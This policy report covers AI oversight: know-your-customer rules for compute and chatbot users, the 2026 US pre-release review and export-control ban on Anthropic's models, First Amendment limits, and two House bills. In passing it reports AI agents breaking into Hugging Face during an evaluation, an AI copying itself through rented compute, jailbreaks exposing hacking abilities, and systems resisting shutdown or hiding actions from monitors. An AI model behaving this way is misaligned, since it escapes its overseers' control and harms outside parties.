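*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was an early proposal to check only large customers. Under the proposal, the US government would require cloud companies to identify any customer about to use as much compute as it took to train a model like GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have covered only a handful of projects at the time. Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip and can convert those hours into computing operations (FLOP), so they could apply the threshold without looking at customers' code or data.

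The check would require the customer to provide proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors. Everyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it would give their date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. The customer would also explain in general terms what the compute was for. The cloud company would keep these records but report only "high-risk" customers to the government, such as a company on a US sanctions list, one with no clear source of money, or one asking for far more compute than current frontier models need. A business that can afford to train a frontier model has probably already given its bank most of this information.

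Egan and Heim also thought the scheme could stop an AI system from renting computers to copy itself, because cloud companies would deal only with verified legal entities. The scheme would not stop a system that had broken into a real customer's account.

They acknowledged other gaps. A cloud company can't easily verify a customer's stated plans, because training a model and running one both keep many chips busy. Small biological models could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. A customer could also split a project among several cloud companies, and those companies might break antitrust law if they compared customer lists to detect it.

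### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed in January 2024, would make cloud companies identify far more people. It grew out of an order President Trump signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and quickly move to others. President Biden's 2023 order on AI extended the effort to the training of large models.

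The identity checks in the proposed rule would apply however little computing power a customer used. An American cloud company would have to collect enough information from every applicant to tell whether they were American, then verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials. It would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP address used for each login, and keep these records for at least two years after the customer last used the account or closed it. The department decided not to require national identification numbers because it considered this unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

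A separate duty to report to the government would apply only when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking. The department would set the technical conditions later. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), it would also include the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's record on cybersecurity.

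A student in Kenya who rented a small server for a website would therefore have to prove their identity, although no one would report them for training AI. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have applied to the student. The two differ because the 2021 order was aimed at hackers, who need very little computing power to launch an attack.

The technology policy group ITIF agreed with that purpose, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some commenters had raised a similar objection with the department in 2021, when they said that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that companies be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about the models they were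 training. Cloud companies would then not have to examine their customers' work, but customers with something to hide could lie about their models.

According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French experts warned President Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The plan would also let the department make cloud companies close the accounts of foreigners it linked to malicious hacking, or restrict accounts from a whole country. Allison and Triolo suggested that countries could instead collect reports from their own AI developers and share selected information with one another.

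The department estimated that the rule would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know whether the rule would cover 25 companies or more than 1,800, most of them small resellers.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none appeared. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, as the law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *Two Weeks In*. The reports on AI training had depended on that order, but the identity checks came from Trump's own order of 2021. In March 2025, a database of AI laws still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted (AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). The Commerce Department appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn it since.

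The department has instead acted against one group of large customers, with its November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, and operators must check the customer's ultimate parent company and count linked data centres together. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by renting chips through a subsidiary or dividing a project among linked sites. Because the rule has a compute threshold, it is much closer to Egan and Heim's proposal than to the 2024 proposal, and it shows that a government can regulate large customers without identifying small ones. But it would not reveal a dangerous project by a company based outside the countries it covers.

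### Ordinary users of a model

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users of Claude to prove who they were. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users need a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. The company Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example when a user appeals, but does not copy them to its own. It promises that it will not train models on the data and will share it with outsiders only when the law requires.

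Anthropic is less clear about when it will ask users to verify their identity. It may ask when a user tries to use "certain capabilities", during a routine check of the platform, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can't tell from this which uses to avoid.

OpenAI has checked the identities of some developers since April 2025. An organisation that wants to build products with certain advanced models must have someone show a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets people who verify their identity use its models for defensive security work with fewer refusals.

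This last use of identity checks benefits honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to refusals because a model lacks the context to tell a defender from an attacker, and a verified name and employer provide some of that context. The check therefore gives security researchers more freedom if they are willing to be identified.

#### What can happen to the documents

In 2025, hackers stole images of identity documents from a company that handled customer support for the chat platform Discord. According to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, Discord counted about 70,000 affected users, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos. Fortune (2026) quotes Discord's statement that this was "not a breach of Discord" but of its supplier, 5CA. Whichever company was breached, the harm to users is hard to undo, because a face or a date of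 birth is much harder to change than a stolen password.

Discord had collected the documents to check ages, but storing them to prevent an AI catastrophe would carry the same risk. The supplier had been using them to review appeals about users' ages. A fair system needs appeals, and someone usually has to look at the documents again to decide an appeal. A check that wrongly rejects many people therefore leaves more documents in storage for hackers to steal.

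Anthropic also relies on an outside company, Persona. Fortune reported in February 2026 that files at Persona had been exposed too, though that does not mean that anyone had stolen users' documents. Using a specialist keeps the images off Anthropic's own systems, but if many companies use the same one, a single theft could expose customers of all of them. EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* cites the Discord breach as a reason to oppose any law that requires age checks.

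### How many innocent people a check would flag

Suppose that 10 million people use a model and 100 of them are malicious. The company's check on users catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 malicious users and about 100,000 others, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the people flagged would be malicious.

If the same check covers only 2,000 large customers of cloud companies, it wrongly flags about 20. An investigator could call all 20 and visit their offices.

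The numbers are illustrative, and a real check could be better or worse. An identity document alone would be unlikely to catch 95% of malicious people, so the company would also need other evidence, such as users' requests to the model. But no plausible improvement would remove the difference between the two cases. To reduce the wrong flags among 10 million users to about 95, the company could wrongly flag only one honest user in 100,000.

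Reviewing the flags might not be very expensive. The Commerce Department estimated that a cloud company would need 20 minutes to identify a customer and record the result. At that rate, 100,000 reviews would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 17 people, which a leading AI company could easily afford. But while an employee could recheck a passport in 20 minutes, finding out why a user has been asking about viruses would probably take longer. To investigate those questions properly, employees would have to read many private conversations.

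The company could make far fewer mistakes by checking only people who want its most dangerous capabilities. If 10,000 users asked for advanced help with biology or hacking, and all 100 malicious users were among them, the same check would flag 95 malicious users and 99 honest ones. This is a good argument for a scheme like OpenAI's cybersecurity programme and against checking everyone. The real result would probably be somewhat worse, because honest virologists and security researchers ask suspicious-looking questions more often than other people.

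### The example of the banks

Supporters and critics of identity checks both cite the rules for banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks record their customers' identities and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. According to de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, the court did so partly because the Act covered specific kinds of transactions and did not let officials see the banks' records without legal process. He thinks a law on AI records could follow the same pattern.

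Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion in the United States on preventing financial crime in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The U.S. figure is more than 200 times the Commerce Department's highest cost estimate for its cloud rule, though it covers much more than identity checks.

It is far less clear how much crime this spending prevents. For more than a decade, regulators barely enforced the duty to report, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. But a bank that fears a penalty has a reason to report anything that might later look suspicious, so more reports don't necessarily mean more criminals caught. Some customers split their money into deposits below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice Congress later made a crime. Others hid behind shell companies. People who wanted to train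 a dangerous model could copy both methods.

Good figures on how many honest people banks have turned away are just as hard to find. The 2024 cloud proposal was better designed in this respect because it would require each cloud company to tell the government every year how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and how many accounts it had refused. Officials would then know the number of refusals, though they would still have to investigate a sample to learn how many were mistakes.

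Banking also gives some support to the fear that governments will find new uses for identity records. The White House planned an executive order on the citizenship of bank customers, then changed course. In American Banker's *Experts celebrate White House reversal on bank citizenship EO*, a critic called the plan a misuse of rules meant to stop financial crime and warned that it would push immigrants out of regulated banks, making their transactions harder to monitor. Overly broad checks on AI users could similarly push people towards running open-weight models on their own computers, where no company would see a dangerous request.

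De Mello Barreto points out that conversations with a chatbot can reveal even more about a person than bank statements do, including what they think and whom they love. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court gave phone location records more protection than it had given bank records, partly because location records were so revealing. De Mello Barreto thinks that a law requiring AI companies to monitor all conversations might therefore be unconstitutional even though the Bank Secrecy Act is not. This makes the bank rules a better precedent for checks on companies that rent compute than for monitoring conversations, because the compute records need to contain only names and amounts.

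### People who can't safely show a document

Some honest people would fail these checks. Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs, digital IDs, student cards and photocopies, so a refugee with only a paper permit could not pass, nor could someone whose government had confiscated their passport. They can ask Anthropic for help, but it does not promise another way to verify them. The 2024 cloud proposal is more lenient. It would let companies verify people without documents and require a procedure for helping legitimate customers who failed, though customers would still have to provide an address and a means of payment.

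A dissident with a valid passport may be afraid to show it. Anthropic's promise not to share the passport image gives little protection if the dissident's government can hack the company that holds it or obtain it through a court. Some dissidents could also lose access if they say truthfully where they live, because Anthropic may ban accounts created in countries it does not serve.

Researchers who look for faults in models have their own reasons to stay anonymous. Testing a safeguard can mean breaking the company's rules, and Anthropic may ban people who do so repeatedly. A banned researcher can open another account unless the company checks identities, so these checks let a company exclude its critics as easily as criminals. Formal permission for independent testing would help, but the company would then know who is investigating it.

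These harms are hard to measure because people who avoid a service out of fear rarely complain to it. The harms hardly arise for the customers in Egan and Heim's scheme, since a company spending $50 million on a training run can produce its registration papers and has a weak claim to build a frontier model in secret.

### Learning less about each person

Companies can avoid checking small cloud customers by setting a compute threshold, and most users of a model by requiring checks only for dangerous capabilities. They can also keep less information about the people they do check. To recognise a banned user who returns, a company could use a secret key to turn the passport number into a code, then keep the code and delete the image of the passport. The same passport would produce the same code next time, but someone who stole the code without the key could not easily work out the number.

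Deleting the image quickly can also make an attacker harder to trace. In a later test of age checks, Discord said it might store what people submitted for up to seven days. The Commerce Department wanted cloud companies to keep identity records for two years so that the police could trace an attacker long after the account had closed. Both periods can be reasonable, since a website that only needs to know someone's age has no reason to find them later. For dangerous AI capabilities, keeping records long enough to trace attackers conflicts with protecting everyone else's records.

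De Mello Barreto suggests legal limits for the records that remain. Software could search conversations only for specified signs of catastrophic misuse, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon, and companies could send the government only the conversations that the software flagged. The police could not use the records to investigate other crimes, and people could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. The ban on other uses would be the most valuable protection for an immigrant or a dissident, if courts enforced it.

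A more ambitious method would let people prove one fact without revealing who they are:

1. A trusted organisation, such as a government office or a university, checks someone's documents and gives them a signed digital credential.
2. When an AI company asks whether the person is, for example, an adult or a qualified biologist, their phone produces a cryptographic proof that the credential says so.
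3. The company verifies the proof without seeing the person's name or document number.
4. The phone also produces a code that is always the same for that company but different for every other one, so the company can ban the person without learning their identity.

The Commerce Department asked in 2024 whether companies had privacy-protecting ways to verify identity. Such methods would suit a chatbot company that needs to confirm only that a user is an adult or has a relevant job. They would be less useful against someone who borrows or steals a credential, and the police could not trace an attacker unless the issuer had kept a way to reveal the attacker's name. A refugee without papers would still need an organisation willing to vouch for them. Anthropic would also have to change its rules, because it currently refuses digital and mobile IDs, which are the kind most likely to support these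 methods.

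## Government approval before a model is released

Identity checks control who can use a model, but a government can go further and decide whether a company may release it at all. Officials could then look for dangers while the model is still easy to contain, but they could also delay a release without good reason or to punish a company they dislike. In 2026, the US government forced one company to withdraw its models and got another to postpone a launch, although Congress had passed no law for this purpose. Those events give some evidence about whether anyone can limit such a power.

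### From voluntary review to a ban

By the spring of 2026, some US officials wanted to test AI models before their public release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, spoke of vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony. The draft would reportedly have asked developers to share advanced models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump was reportedly worried that the order would hold American companies back in competing with China.

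On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a review in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
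3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers could decline to take part. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. But the order does not specify when the public may have access to a covered model. As Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, and the partners could then keep their privileged access indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined, and that the review would miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out.

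Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, and it had refused. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials feared that a jailbreak, apparently reported by Amazon, would give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. One official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Although the order named only foreign nationals, Transformer thought officials knew it would force Anthropic to cut off everyone.

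OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days, which allowed Fable to return. On 8 July, 12 days after the planned public release of GPT-5.6, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a full launch.

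The executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the details of the voluntary review. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August, officials explained the framework to more than ten companies at a closed meeting. Gao (2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*) reported that some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, and that no single official was in charge. The framework exempts open-weight models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

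Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House what standards it used to judge a model. In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the review framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public did not know which models it covered.

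### Did the government create a licence?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, says the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to a company that refused. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point to Gao, saying that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

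The evidence for this reading is good but indirect. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request, and Axios described the later decision as the government's to make. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company may have shared their concern about the model. It is unclear whether other developers have had to wait for similar approval since July, because the White House has not published the rules.

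The Center for American Progress does not oppose the power itself. It thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its main objection is that the president can use the power alone and in secret. Hypothetically, he could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, who might never learn of it under the present arrangement.

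Just Security's "chokepoint" article gives a different reason for companies to cooperate. A chokepoint is a place in a network that others have to pass through, so whoever controls it can reward friends and exclude enemies. The article predicted that the leading AI companies would join the review willingly because they would help write the rules and could gain privileged access for themselves and their partners. It argued that a compulsory review would be no better, since it would only make the leading companies' advantage more permanent.

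That article came out before the order against Anthropic, and it underestimated what the government could force companies to do. It predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system without a basis in statute. The Commerce Department found a basis in export-control law, and the ban ended when the department itself withdrew it.

Other critics think the executive order was too weak. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map*, by an author at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls for mandatory review because a voluntary system can't restrain a reckless developer, or one that cooperates today and changes its mind next year. The article acknowledges that testing a model is harder than testing a drug, because a model's behaviour depends on later training, on its users and on the systems it is connected to. But hacking is easier to test than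 most dangers, since a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to.

This is a good argument for compulsory testing but a weaker one for compulsory approval. Testers can show that a model breaks into a certain kind of server, but they can't tell from a benchmark score whether the model helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

The order against Anthropic also gave many safety advocates part of what they had wanted. Transformer wrote that private companies should not decide alone what risks society must bear. But it called the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. A defender of the order could reply that a government without a suitable law has to use the laws it has. That argument would justify one emergency order more easily than keeping the framework secret months later.

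### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Transformer also found it hard to tell whether officials in June wanted to protect the public or crush a company they disliked. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over military uses of Claude. That label can shut a company out of defence work.

The California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while the appeals court upheld another under a different law. The appeals court split two to one on 25 September, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the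 appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Although neither court was ruling on the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, the California ruling is the best evidence that the fear of retaliation is realistic, because a judge found that the same administration had punished the same company for its speech. The appeals ruling shows how hard retaliation can be to prove when officials also have a plausible security reason for acting, as they would in almost any dispute over a frontier model.

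The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that the June order was not motivated only by a grudge against Anthropic. OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, yet the government asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 too, and the two delays were of similar length. But the government approached OpenAI privately before its launch, whereas its order to Anthropic was public and cut off existing customers. Anthropic's refusal to pause could explain the difference, but so could hostility toward the company. Published standards would at least let a court compare how officials had applied them to the two companies.

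### Prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint because it stops people from speaking before anyone can judge what they have to say. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close "malicious" newspapers, but said a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 the court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified a ban. Under these cases, a government can block speech to prevent a disaster only with strong evidence of a specific danger.

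The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to get each film approved by a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. If the board had banned a film, the cinema would have had to start a court case itself, with no guarantee of a quick answer. The court said that a licensing scheme for films needed these safeguards:

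- The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
- The censor must prove in court that the law does not protect the film.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The government's treatment of AI models in 2026 would fail on all of these points. The executive order limits one stage of the review to 30 days but sets no date for public release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could promise only to work towards a full launch "as fast as we can". Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks how long a review can last and what happens when the time runs out.

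The Commerce Department did not have to justify its order to a judge before it took effect, so Anthropic had to obey first and could challenge it only afterwards. A challenge would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

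A company that agrees to an informal request has no order to appeal. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" books, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were formally free to ignore the lists but had good reason to be afraid, so the court treated the practice as censorship. OpenAI could make the same argument about GPT-5.6 if it could show that it had agreed out of fear, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next model has little reason to try.

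#### Whether this law covers AI models

Courts have not decided whether releasing an AI model is speech. The closest precedent concerns encryption. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. The panel applied *Freedman* and found the export controls of the time unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and did not let applicants appeal to a court. But the full court cancelled the ruling by agreeing to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

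Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody can read a trained model's parameters this way, so a court might protect an article about a training method and still treat the model as a machine. But people use the model to write, and its answers are words. A court might also treat selling access to Fable over the internet differently from publishing a model's parameters, since the customer gets only the answers.

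*Freedman* may not apply even if the First Amendment does. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in parks. The city did not judge what people would say at the events, so it did not have to go to court each time it refused a permit. The government would argue that the NSA likewise tests what a model can do and does not judge the opinions in its output. Whether that argument succeeds might depend on the danger being tested for, because breaking into a computer looks more like conduct, while explaining how to make a pathogen looks more like speech.

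A secret framework could be unlawful under either precedent. The Chicago decision still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. Judges could read classified standards in private, but a developer that hasn't seen them can't know whether its model meets them or argue that officials misapplied them.

Someone also has to bring a case. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a post by Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who fears locking in bad rules early. Ball considers the First Amendment questions the most important in AI law and asks who outside the AI companies could sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people claimed that officials had pressured social media companies into removing their posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they had not shown that the pressure caused the removals. Customers who lost Fable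 on the day of a public order could more easily show that the order caused the loss.

Ball acknowledged that people who work on AI safety reasonably worry that a free speech victory in court might also endanger the milder regulation he supports. If judges gave models the same protection as newspapers, a company could use the ruling to challenge a compulsory safety test as well as a ban.

### Two bills in Congress

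Congress could settle much of this without waiting for the courts. On 23 July, House members introduced two bipartisan bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Both bills would let the government stop a model, but neither would require developers to get permission before releasing one.

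| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | One of several listed incidents has already happened |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days at first, then 90-day periods, renewable without limit | No limit stated |
| Appeal to the department | Decision within 30 days; the Secretary must show adequate evidence | Decision within 5 days; silence counts as refusal |
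| Appeal to a court | Usually only after the first order has become a final one | Available at once; the company has 60 days to file |
| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | Report to Congress |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act defines the danger much more precisely than the executive order. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an attack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Information already available elsewhere in a similar form does not count, so officials would have to consider marginal risk.

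A final order would have to give reasons. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them. Congress would get a copy within three days. These rules would have addressed many of the complaints about the June order.

Court review would still come late. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment and, in an emergency, without warning the company. Until the order became final, judges could hear only a claim that the law was unconstitutional. A company that asked for a hearing on the first day might wait 30 days for a decision by an official chosen by the Secretary. The ban on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar ban could begin and end before any judge was allowed to examine the evidence.

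When a judge did review a final order, the company would usually have to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, whereas *Freedman* put the burden of proof on the film censor. One reason for the difference is that wrongly allowing a film does less damage than wrongly allowing a model that helps people make a pathogen. But Congress could still let a court suspend weak provisional orders within days while leaving strong ones in force.

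The bill also tries to stop presidents from using other laws to avoid these rules. This procedure would be the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ignore an order that restricted its model for that reason in any other way, and sue. But the bill doesn't cover orders issued for other reasons. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, the government cited national security when it used export controls in June. A future Commerce Secretary could use them again by saying that a model threatened national security in some less drastic way. To close this gap, Congress would have to cover every order that takes a model off the American market, whatever reason officials give.

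#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The government could order a shutdown only after a listed incident, such as a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing unintended harm that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million.

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The bill's text fits neither event well. Officials withdrew Fable because of what a jailbreak might let people do, but the bill does not list a fear of future misuse as an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, but the bill excludes events that occur in structured testing.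 A court might decide that the agents had left the test when they broke into another company, but Congress could easily say so in the bill.

The bill is very broad in another respect, because its list includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An AI agent that misunderstood its task and booked the wrong flight might meet that definition. The government's response would have to be proportionate, but the order would have no expiry date, and an appeal would not suspend it. The bill also leaves export controls available as an alternative.

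The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Until Congress passes a law, the executive branch can keep using its existing powers.

### What a better law could fix

Safety and accountability conflict less than they seem to. The NSA has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and a foreign government could learn what worries American officials. The White House could still publish which developers should submit a model, how long a decision takes and how to appeal.

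If a model can be released whenever officials miss the deadline for reviewing it, an understaffed agency might let a dangerous one through. If the model stays blocked instead, officials can stop a company's product by doing nothing. *Freedman v. Maryland* requires film censors to approve a film or go to court within a short time, and a legislature could set a similar rule for AI. Officials who needed more time would ask a judge for it and explain what they were still testing. Judges would need technical advisers to review these requests properly.

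#### Independent audits

Auditors could reduce reliance on one official's judgment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see the developer's records at any time, and would judge whether the benefits of the developer's models outweighed the catastrophic risks, given its precautions. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

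A judge could compare a report by such a verifier with the government's claims. But the bill protects verifiers from the AI industry much better than it protects them from the government. A new Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would grant their licences and could revoke them, so a verifier might hesitate to say that the Secretary was exaggerating a danger. Fixed terms for the Under Secretary, or a separate board to decide on licences, would reduce this pressure.

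The new office would also have to write rules for developers and verifiers within 180 days, then process incident reports and advise on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for giving the office these duties while doing little to set it up. An agency without enough experts would depend on the companies' own accounts of their models, or block models it did not understand.

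#### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of deciding which individual models are dangerous. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change too quickly for a regulator to judge each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that officials could update the criteria for a dangerous model fast enough.

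Relatively cheap further training can make a model much more capable, and a rule for the whole company would still apply afterwards. Such a rule could also cover what the company does before a release, including how it protects its models from theft and controls its own AI agents. Approval before release would not have helped against the attack on Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by compute (more than 10^26 FLOP) but reserves its heaviest duties for the companies that spend the most. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a later administration could not use the law to regulate universities and start-ups.

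Like a high compute threshold, regulating companies would miss small biological models. It would also miss a small company that retrained someone else's model for hacking. The government would still need a way to stop a particular model in an emergency.

A permanent supervisor would also have more ways to punish a company than an official who only approves releases. It could demand records, criticise the company's precautions or open repeated investigations, without issuing a ban that a court could overturn. After the Pentagon dispute, a company would have reason to want written standards and a quick appeal for all these decisions.

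## Whether safety rules protect the largest AI companies from competition

A company with hundreds of lawyers can cope with a regulator that demands records, audits and safety plans. A company with one lawyer may struggle. Critics often conclude that AI safety rules exist to protect the largest developers, but this runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Large companies ask for rules in order to block their rivals.
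- Rules block rivals, whatever anyone's motive was.
- A few companies would dominate anyway, because training a frontier model costs so much.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, if the cost of training already keeps rivals out, a large company has little reason to lobby for rules that would do the same.

### What the companies have asked for

In September 2026, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing "very dangerous". According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, he objected to people close to the two companies funding campaigns for stricter rules, and said "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". His complaint is more credible because he owns shares in Anthropic and would profit from such an oligopoly, though he also backs other technology companies.

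Recent laws only partly support his suspicion. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. Anthropic supported California's SB 53. But the model law that Anthropic proposed applied only to the largest developers, so it would have done little to burden small ones.

Several technology trade groups opposed SB 53 or demanded changes. Legislators responded by dropping compulsory audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The higher threshold exempts more smaller companies from the full duties, so a group that wanted to impose costs on start-ups would have had no reason to welcome it.

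CSIS also found that the most burdensome state proposals had failed, while bills that mostly required what leading companies already did had become law. Those companies benefit whether or not they intended to, because they have already paid for safety procedures that a newcomer would have to create. Their motives still affect how far legislators should trust their advice.

### Why a fixed cost favours large companies

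Suppose a rule costs every company $5 million a year for auditors, lawyers and security staff. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance. A company with $20 million would spend 25%, and might have to stop hiring engineers. If the law exempts the smaller company, it pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the larger one.

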